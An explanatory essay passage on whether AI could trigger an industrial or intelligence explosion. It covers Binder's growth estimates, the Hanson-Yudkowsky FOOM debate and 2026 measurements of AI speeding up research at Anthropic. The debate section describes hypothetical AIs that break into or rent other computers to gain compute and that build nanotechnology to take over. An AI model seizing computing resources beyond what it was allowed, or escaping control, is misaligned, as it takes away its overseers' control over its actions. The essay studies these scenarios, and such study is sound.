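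Binder replaced human workers with robots and computers, and otherwise kept the production methods of 2017. The detailed version, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, allows for construction delays and costlier mining. It gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run at the level they could reach in an emergency, and nine months if they never stop. These are maximum rates, with nothing left for consumption. Reinvesting half of output would lengthen the doubling time to about 20 months.

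The cost of robots hardly affects the result because it is small compared with the wages they replace. A robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous running. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in a little over two years at today's rate of plant use.

Binder's fastest-growing economy consists mostly of industries such as machinery, metals and construction, and makes few consumer goods. Manufacturing's tenth of output today reflects what people choose to buy, so it is a poor guide to what an economy would make if it mainly copied itself. This is a good reason not to settle the question with Hanson's percentages. But Binder measures physical output, not its value, and haircuts and childcare could stay scarce while steel production doubled every year.

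Existing production methods might allow even faster growth. Binder's follow-up, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, estimates doubling times of four to eight months if factories remove offices and other things only human workers need, run more like the best plants, and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Older methods also help. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies bought more and more machinery to save labour. If robot workers were cheap, an old steel mill design with many workers and little equipment could be better.

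Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, extends the sequence to nanotechnology. It describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year.
3. Molecular machines take over production and copy themselves in a few days or weeks.

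In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call the last stage atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for doubling every week. The estimate for robots is much better supported than the one for molecular machines, because factories, robots and tables of what industries buy already exist.

An engineer commenting on Binder's follow-up estimated that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller. With other improvements, the speedup would cut the doubling time of a self-copying machine shop from about a year to about five weeks. Some processes, such as heating in ovens, don't follow the rule. But the estimate suggests that manufacturers could shorten the copying time gradually by shrinking their equipment, without waiting for machines that place single molecules.

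Robot production is already growing quickly, though not through this loop, because people still build and finance the robots. This is the growth of a young industry. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that humanoid output was about 16,000 in 2025 and is doubling every six months. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, only five doublings above the 2025 level.

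### What could slow it down

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that such forecasts assume machines won't be able to do all the work, which is a prediction about technology, not economics. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more cautious. It weighs nine counterarguments, finds most unlikely to be decisive, and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

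Binder argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that those workers can learn the task. Twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, after which the remaining task limits further growth unless machines can do it by then.

Computer chips raise a similar problem. Commenters on the first part of Binder's analysis doubted that more money could rapidly expand such a complicated industry. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted not having studied them in detail. Their small share is weak evidence that they won't limit growth, because the precision gears that limit humanoid production are also a small part of the economy.

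**Scarce materials.** Almost all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy ten times larger with the same wiring would need about 8 billion tonnes in all, more than the 5 to 6 billion that geologists think remain in the ground. At one doubling a year, the problem arrives in little more than three years. Binder's answer is aluminium, which is plentiful and already carries most long-distance power. Nanotechnology would help further, as Hanson agreed in *My Critique Of Drexler*, because its products would need fewer rare elements. (He doubted only that it would come soon or suddenly, and guessed that it was one to three centuries away.)

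Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear electricity would take closer to two years than one to double. Sunlight sets a harder limit. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew in step with output, it would equal all of that sunlight after 13 doublings. That would take 13 years if output doubled every year, but only three months if faster copying let it double every week.

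One reader of Binder's work questioned whether demand would keep up with output, asking who would be buying a car every other day. Demand could support growth for a while, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would depend on people or governments wanting something almost without limit, such as military power.

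Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not to stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than one that didn't. The delay could still be large, and the four-to-eight-month estimate leaves it out by assuming that approvals take no time.

Permits would slow nanofactories far more than robot factories, if governments could enforce them on a machine the size of a printer. The difference can be estimated with Binder's equation for construction delays. Suppose a robot factory produces equipment equal in value to its own every year, but new equipment takes six months to start working. Ignoring wear, output doubles about every 12 months. If each new factory also waits two years for a permit, the doubling time rises to about 22 months. For a nanofactory that copies itself in a week, the same two and a half years of waiting would raise the doubling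 time from five days to almost six months.

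## Whether one group's discovery could be decisive: Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Growth models like Binder's treat the economy as a whole, so they can't show whether everyone would speed up together or one group would leave the rest behind. One laboratory's discovery could decide everything that follows if improvements stay with whoever made them, but it would be only one contribution among thousands if they spread quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in November and December 2008, which were reprinted with selected comments in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

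Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", his name for a fast and local jump in ability. Within weeks or hours, he thought, one system would become far more intelligent than anything else, and it would probably develop molecular nanotechnology along the way. Hanson doubted that the jump would be fast or local, but his growth figures allowed for a world economy that doubles within months, and he wrote that the main disagreement was about locality.

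### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them and to keep the main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

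Tools often help to make better tools, and Hanson thought that whole sets sometimes improve together in a kind of storm. But these storms usually die out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. They were years ahead of everyone else and working on the kind of loop that UberTool plans. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually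 come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also expected good ideas to leak to competitors. He listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead tends to grow if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink if rivals can copy the leader, work to the same standards or sell one another parts. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because know-how had come to spread much more easily between competitors.

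Suppose a leader's better tools increase its lead by 20% a month, while copying by rivals reduces it by 30%. The lead then shrinks by 10% a month, and only 28% of it is left after a year. If copying reduces the lead by just 10% a month, it grows by 10% a month and is about three times as large after a year. So self-improvement can make a discovery decisive only if it adds to the lead faster than copying reduces it.

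Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought Engelbart had failed because his project lacked it. Engelbart's tools made programmers somewhat more productive, but not enough to invent much better tools soon afterwards, so k stayed below 1.

He also suggested a test of whether such a loop matters, using the chip maker Intel, whose engineers design chips on computers. The loop is important if much faster or slower computers would change Intel's progress tremendously. If they would change it only slightly, something else is driving the progress. The test is useful because it turns a dispute about the word "recursive" into a question of fact, though Hanson complained that Yudkowsky never said how large a "tremendous" change had to be.

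### A factory that needs no suppliers

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked whether nanotechnology could let a country or company turn an early lead into control of the world. Computers had not done this, even though people used them to build better computers. One reason was that computing pioneers depended on suppliers. Engelbart, for example, had to buy his chips and electricity from companies whose products he couldn't improve. Yudkowsky called a series of improvements in which each leads to the next a cascade, and wrote, "Your cascades can only go through what you do locally".

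A nanofactory could replace its own supply chain, because atoms are available everywhere and it could make solar cells to power itself. Its owners could therefore improve every step of production, keep all the gains and grow independently of the world economy. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build a self-replicating nanomachine, with one finishing a week before the rest. Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead seems long enough to be decisive.

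Yudkowsky then argued against his own scenario. A group with replicators would also need weapons or a means of surveillance to govern anything, and somebody would have to design those. Other countries would still have nuclear missiles, which would deter anyone armed with crude nanotechnology.

Self-replication also comes in degrees. A machine might make 25% of itself, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If twenty-five countries are racing to develop self-replication and sharing some of their results, none of them will suddenly have it while the rest have nothing.

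The table shows what these percentages mean for a group that spends $1 million on parts its factories can't make, if materials and energy are free. The group gets factories worth the money spent divided by (1 − f), where f is the share a factory makes itself. The same formula applies to a feedback process with k below 1.

| Share the factory makes itself | Value of factories from $1 million of bought parts |
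|---|---|
| 25% | $1.3 million |
| 50% | $2 million |
| 90% | $10 million |
| 99% | $100 million |
| 99.9% | $1 billion |
| 100% | no limit |

So Yudkowsky was right that nothing special has to happen on any particular day, but the early steps are more gradual than the late ones. Going from 25% to 50% raises the result by half, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A country that completes the last few per cent a month before its rivals could still gain a great deal in that month.

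As long as the group has to buy even one part, though, its growth depends on the supplier, which can stop delivering. If each factory needs one chip and the supplier delivers 1,000 a week, the group can add at most 1,000 factories a week, however many it already has.

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might arrive gradually, mainly because design would stay difficult even after manufacturing became easy. He admired *Nanosystems* but thought Drexler was too optimistic about debugging, because Drexler assumed that a faulty part fails "visibly, immediately, and without side effects". Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them to make software do what people want. This is a good argument because it holds even if all the chemistry works. It also fits Vinge's view that human design ability limits progress.

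Hanson doubted that the factory would be self-sufficient. In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he quoted in the debate, he wrote that futurists keep imagining something like a small independent tribe, though people have grown rich by depending on strangers. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but groups of the same size that trade remain far ahead.

Hanson added in "Whither Manufacturing?" that no general law makes production increasingly local. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output rises roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area. A plant twice as long, wide and high therefore makes eight times as much for about four times the cost, which halves the cost per unit. Local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the best size depends on the product. He also thought it far from obvious that anyone could fully automate manufacturing without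 full AI, because producers often don't know how they achieve their quality.

Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own chips, even though sending data to a specialised machine elsewhere costs almost nothing. But he and Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase gradually.

Trade makes production cheaper, as Hanson said, but a group might accept higher costs to keep its improvements to itself. A group that starts with a thousandth of the world's output needs about ten doublings to catch up. If its output doubles every four weeks while everyone else's takes years to double, it catches up in less than a year. If its rivals have similar factories and double their output every five weeks, it gains one doubling on them every 20 weeks and takes nearly four years to catch up, which leaves them plenty of time to copy its methods. Self-sufficiency is therefore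 decisive only if the others grow much more slowly.

### Fifty minutes ahead

Yudkowsky then supposed that nanotechnology had arrived gradually and peacefully in many countries, which were now racing to create uploads. With nanocomputers already available, the first working uploads might run at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, an upload would do 347 days of thinking in 50 minutes.

| Speed compared with a person | Thought in 50 minutes | Thought in one day |
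|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 30 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 1 | 50 minutes | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 347 days | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 95 years | 2,700 years |

In Yudkowsky's example, one country finds a way to make its uploads think 50% faster, 50 minutes before anyone else does. In those 50 minutes, rival uploads get 347 days of thought and the leader's get 521, a difference of about half a year. Yudkowsky supposed that the leader's uploads would find a couple more improvements of the same size in that time. They would then run 3.4 times as fast as at the start, and 2.25 times as fast as rivals who had just discovered the first improvement.

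Yudkowsky concluded that races become less stable as machines take over more of their own production and research. At present, news of a 50% better battery changes little, because someone has to build a factory before anyone can buy the battery. If every country could rebuild its equipment immediately, the same news might cause a military crisis within minutes.

The arithmetic applies to thinking but not to experiments. If all the teams are heading for the same upper limit on intelligence, the leader reaches it just 50 minutes before the others, which matters only if it can use that time to stop them.

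Hanson asked whether the scenario required factories that could double in much less than a day. Yudkowsky thought not, because something like a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would run enough uploads. But he agreed that the advantage would disappear if uploads arrived before fast computers. At a hundredth of human speed, even a full day's lead would be worth only 14 minutes of human thought. So in this example, nanotechnology supplies the speed and a different discovery starts the runaway. (Yudkowsky didn't believe the scenario himself. He expected someone to use nanocomputers to create a dangerous AI by brute force first.)

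### Why AI might be different

Hanson warned that people can turn almost any technology into a winner-take-all war by expecting one, and asked why AI would be worse than other technologies. Yudkowsky replied that the answer depends on how steep progress is. If progress is smooth enough, nobody gets far ahead even when everyone keeps secrets. He thought nanotechnology was probably steeper than that, so one group would dominate unless the competitors shared their results. He expected AI to be steeper still, and said one project might make a discovery that let it take over even after years of sharing results.

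One of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that one group's discovery could be decisive was unused hardware capacity. A processor in 2008 could take about two billion steps a second, whereas a neuron fires about a hundred times a second at most. Nobody knew how to use that speed for advanced thinking, but whoever worked it out could run the result on existing computers.

He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to complete its planned improvements. The AI then rents or breaks into other computers and gets perhaps ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it work only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement also benefits from the extra hardware.

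The extra hardware could therefore raise k from below 1 to above 1. But it can do this only once, because it is a stockpile, like Drexler's designs made before the first assembler. Competitors might also be able to rent the same machines.

Yudkowsky also expected insight to matter more than Hanson did. He thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that a few deep discoveries could improve it enormously. Hanson thought that content, the mass of small things a mind knows, might matter much more. In a 2010 post he compared minds with cities. He argued that nobody worries about a team discovering a deep theory of cities and using it to build one that outcompetes all the rest, because a city's success depends mostly on getting many details right.

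Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would improve it a millionfold. He thought this "nowhere near enough", because he estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from being unimportant to being able to take over the world. That is about 66 doublings (he wrote sixty), or one every two and a half hours if the growth takes a week.

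Yudkowsky answered that this wasn't his forecast. He expected people to spend some years pushing an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before developing nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. He wrote that an explosion lasting two years would be enough for his argument. This slower version is more believable, but it would be easier to stop because, as Hanson pointed out, if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

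Yudkowsky also argued that improvements would stay inside the project that made them, because AI projects shared very little. Their designs differed so much in 2008 that one program could rarely use what another had learned, and it was easier to start again from the data. Hanson replied that a new technology usually begins in many forms and later settles on a standard. If most AI developers used a common architecture and traded content, the whole industry could grow very quickly without one company getting far ahead.

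By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved partly towards this view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he now called a shared explosion "not completely unthinkable". He accepted that knowledge crosses borders, which stops a leading country from pulling further and further ahead. Chimpanzees did fall behind human ancestors, because the genes for better brains couldn't pass between the species.

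Yudkowsky still thought that large enough gains would outweigh any sharing. He gave an example, which he admitted was too extreme, of a simple trick that leads to superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds. Anyone else would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time. This is correct, but it depends entirely on the assumed speed, which was the other half of the dispute.

Yudkowsky's most general argument was about recursive self-improvement. Human brains stayed roughly constant while people built up science and technology, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He argued that this process should either run out of improvements quickly or explode. Gradual progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

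The growth equation that Sandberg discusses does not support this, because it allows a wide range of outcomes between a complete halt and an explosion. For any exponent φ from 0 up to 1, growth continues for ever. If φ is one half, for example, knowledge eventually grows with the square of time. Depending on its time scale, growth within that range might still look like a standstill or an explosion to the people watching. In a comment, Yudkowsky accepted that weak returns could make the loop slower than progress without it. The part of his argument that still holds is that past growth is a poor guide once machines do the research.

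Hanson has kept to his position. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he explains steady economic growth by noting that innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". That is a good reason to doubt any particular candidate for a trigger, but it doesn't rule one out, since Yudkowsky claimed that AI would not be typical. He compared it to the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, and considered farming too minor to belong with them. Hanson saw no reason to accept that comparison, and there are too few such events to settle the disagreement from history.

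### The least that would be enough

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked how capable a machine must be to start an intelligence explosion. He thought Good's requirement, that it surpass everyone at everything, was much too strict. Natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced the human brain after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human researchers are far more intelligent than natural selection but try far fewer designs, and they had not started an explosion in about sixty years of work on AI.

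A machine with less insight than a computer scientist might still improve itself, because it could try many more possibilities than the scientist and search far more efficiently than natural selection. It could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas the intelligence of early humans didn't help determine which mutation came next.

Yudkowsky argued that an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, is not enough for sustained self-improvement, because it can speed itself up only once. He thought the equivalent of many fast copies of von Neumann working on computer science would be enough, since if they couldn't build anything better than themselves, people couldn't either. His median guess for the threshold lay between these, well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

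Researchers keep building systems with untried combinations of intelligence and amount of search, and so far none has set off an intelligence explosion. To estimate the chance that the next one will, Yudkowsky suggested Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2). After 18 failures, the chance of success on the next try is 5%, and the chance of at least one success in the next 20 tries is 51%. The calculation assumes that success is possible and that all tries are alike, so it can't show that the threshold exists.

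In *Singularity, part 4*, a Foresight Institute essay written before the 2010s, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall compared the key steps in the two fields. Nanotechnologists knew to some extent what they were trying to build, because they could describe a manufacturing system that makes its own parts. The key step in AI was a mind that extends itself, and nobody really knew how to make one. Hall still expected AI sooner. He guessed that researchers would find its "secret trick" within a decade and that robots of the 2020s would learn new tasks as people do. He expected early laboratory nanomachines in 2030 or even 2040 if nanotechnology had no major research programme.

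Hall's comparison helps explain why an AI breakthrough might surprise everyone. Rivals building nanofactories could compare progress by how much of itself each factory can make. If the missing step in AI is an unknown idea, nobody can tell how close anyone is. But researchers would be just as unable to describe the solution in advance if AI needed thousands of small improvements, as Hanson expected, so not knowing how to build it doesn't mean that one idea is missing.

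### Predictions that can now be checked

Both men also predicted how AI would develop before any intelligence explosion. A later post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares their predictions, although one reader thought Hanson would not have accepted its interpretation of his. Even so, several of the predictions are specific enough to check.

Hanson expected brain uploads to come before other human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that this now looks less likely, because machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading.

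Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He preferred Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless, and he was right. Today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of data, and their basic design is fairly simple. But Hanson had also said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what people already know, and these models get that knowledge from their training data.

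Yudkowsky also did well on generality. He doubted that a machine could replace a human at a job such as biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. The leading models are general, and developers adapt the same model to very different kinds of work.

His predictions about hardware were less accurate. He suspected that a mind roughly equal to a human's could run on a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, though he called this a very rough estimate. He also expected a small group of programmers to be enough to teach an AI in its early stages. The leading models instead came from large companies with huge data centres. Someone may yet find a design that runs on a desktop, but so far progress has been too expensive and too visible for a small, unnoticed group to take the lead.

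The evidence on sharing mostly favours Hanson. Leading developers use variations on the same basic architecture, and some publish models that anyone can download, though companies keep many of their methods secret. Yudkowsky was right that engineers can't simply copy what one model has learned into another with a different design, but they can get round much of that difficulty by training one model on the other's answers.

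In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, a self-improving AI learns to predict protein structures, then orders custom proteins from a laboratory and uses them to build nanotechnology. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020. It was a specialised program that did not improve itself, so predicting protein structures did not require an intelligence explosion. DeepMind's advantage also didn't last, because an academic group came close to matching AlphaFold within a year.

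The most direct test is Yudkowsky's own list of things that shouldn't happen. One was that programmers would smoothly improve an AI that did little to modify itself, bringing it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human and slightly beyond, without an intelligence explosion. By late 2026, AI outperforms experts at some kinds of intellectual work, and people reached that point largely by training one model after another. Yudkowsky had allowed for smooth progress up to average human ability, but said it would count against him to some degree.

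The later part of that prediction is harder to judge. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI research as well as people can, and most of the progress since 2008 came before any system was close to that.

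## AI that does AI research: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the leading laboratories were measuring how close their systems were to doing AI research as well as people. In their version of Good's loop, many copies of a model, rather than one brilliant machine, write code, run experiments and analyse the results, much like a research department. The laboratory uses their findings to train the next model, and copies of that model do the same work better.

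As long as people do part of the research, they slow down the rest. If copies of an AI system could do all of it, a laboratory could gain researchers just by making its software more efficient, because the same chips would then run more copies.

### Where the line falls

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, asked when this loop would speed up by itself, without any new chips. The answer depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort ever spent doubles. Software quality has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI work to the same standard. The loop speeds up if r is above 1, just as a chain reaction grows if k is above 1.

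The dividing line is r = 1 because each doubling of total effort takes twice as much new work as the one before. If r is 1.2, the software is 2.3 times as good after one round, so 2.3 times as many AI researchers share twice as much work, and the next round takes 13% less time. If r is 0.8, the software is only 1.74 times as good, and the next round takes 15% longer. In the table, both cases start with a round of twelve months.

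| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Length of round 5 | 21 months | 7 months |
| Length of round 10 | 42 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for all ten rounds | 20 years | 5.8 years |
| Improvement in software | 256 times | 4,096 times |

With r at 1.2, the formula gives a total of less than two more years for all later rounds, though physical limits would stop the process first. The length of the first round matters at least as much as r. If fully automated research finished the first round in one month, ten rounds would take about six months with r at 1.2 and twenty months with r at 0.8. Even at 0.8, the result would be a 256-fold improvement in twenty months, which would look like an explosion to anyone living through it, although the process would be slowing down.

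Researchers estimate r by comparing the past growth of research effort with the past growth of software efficiency. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also assumed that r would fall as the software approached its limits. In their simulations, an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Most of the inputs are judgements, so these probabilities are the considered opinions of two people, worked out consistently.

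One objection is that laboratories have to train each new model from scratch, which can take months. In a third Forethought paper, Davidson argued that this would slow an explosion without preventing it. A laboratory could use a fourfold gain in efficiency to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in a quarter of the time. It could therefore shorten its training runs as its methods improved, though each new model would then improve by less.

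### Experiments need chips

A bigger objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. If the number of chips stays the same, a million extra researchers may spend their time waiting to use them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, just as every bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. Above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of computing power for experiments. The table shows how much research output grows if only labour increases, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

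| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their simpler model gave a value of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion. Their other model is based on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best AI models. As those AI models grew, the same computing power allowed fewer such experiments. This model gave a value near zero, in which case a shortage of chips would stop the explosion.

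The choice between these models depends on how well small experiments predict results in large AI models. Four companies over a decade provide little data to settle this. The data also come from years when people did the research, and a thousandfold increase in AI labour is far beyond anything the companies have tried.

The bottleneck could also be something other than chips. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has argued that much faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. This is his own view, and some colleagues disagree. A reader commenting on his analysis had seen this in product development, where people now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

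### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has made the most direct measurement so far. Its staff were at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. In November, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

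The public evidence is mostly an index that combines many test scores on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers brings the figure down to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less specialised for tests than its competitors' are. The scale is another weakness. A statistical model sets its units, so ten points near the top may not represent the same amount of progress as ten near the bottom.

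Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased internal models are included.

Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for the 80% estimate.

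If the 80% is right, AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, derived this figure from METR's estimates. Even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%.

The effect on the researchers themselves must be larger still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubled pace:

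1. Ability grows through better methods and through more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better methods come from labour and from experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

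Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, which Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, found surprisingly close. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that a staff survey in it was of little use as evidence of risk, partly because the sample was small. By February, METR (2026) had trial data suggesting that newer tools do speed programmers up, but its method was no longer reliable because many programmers didn't want to do half their tasks without AI.

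None of this yet shows which side of the line r is on. A one-time doubling of the pace would deliver ten years of progress every five years, whereas in a runaway the pace keeps rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's third step works against acceleration. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace doubled.

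### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra summarises it as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company reaches the threshold if it observes such progress or expects it.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). That version's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

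In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Cotra thought METR's results meant the company had already crossed it. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the dispute is mostly about disclosure.

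Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of its research that AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as a figure all laboratories could publish. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Its model Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

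By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely by itself. Campbell (2026) used the 26% figure in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude rated its own role, but the rise is so steep that rating errors probably can't explain all of it. However, the share of work Claude leads is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

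### Longer tasks

METR also measures each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold before.

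When models are already reliable, a small improvement can greatly lengthen their horizon, so a longer horizon does not mean a proportionally cleverer machine. If a model has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, a horizon of 27 hours means a 2.5% risk per hour, and cutting that risk to 1.25% doubles the horizon to about 55 hours. The longer horizon is still useful because research consists of long tasks.

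Long tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its collection. It had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates.

Other changes in how companies build models can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration on three of four measures of ability, around the time when developers began training models to reason step by step, a method people invented. The fourth measure, which gave models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Human inventions could have caused part of the latest acceleration, which is why METR's redacted evidence about causes is so important.

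### Better predictions

On 22 November, OpenAI published figures on a more basic kind of progress, in pretraining. In this stage, a language model learns to predict text before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers should report how well their models predict text. He regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from prediction.

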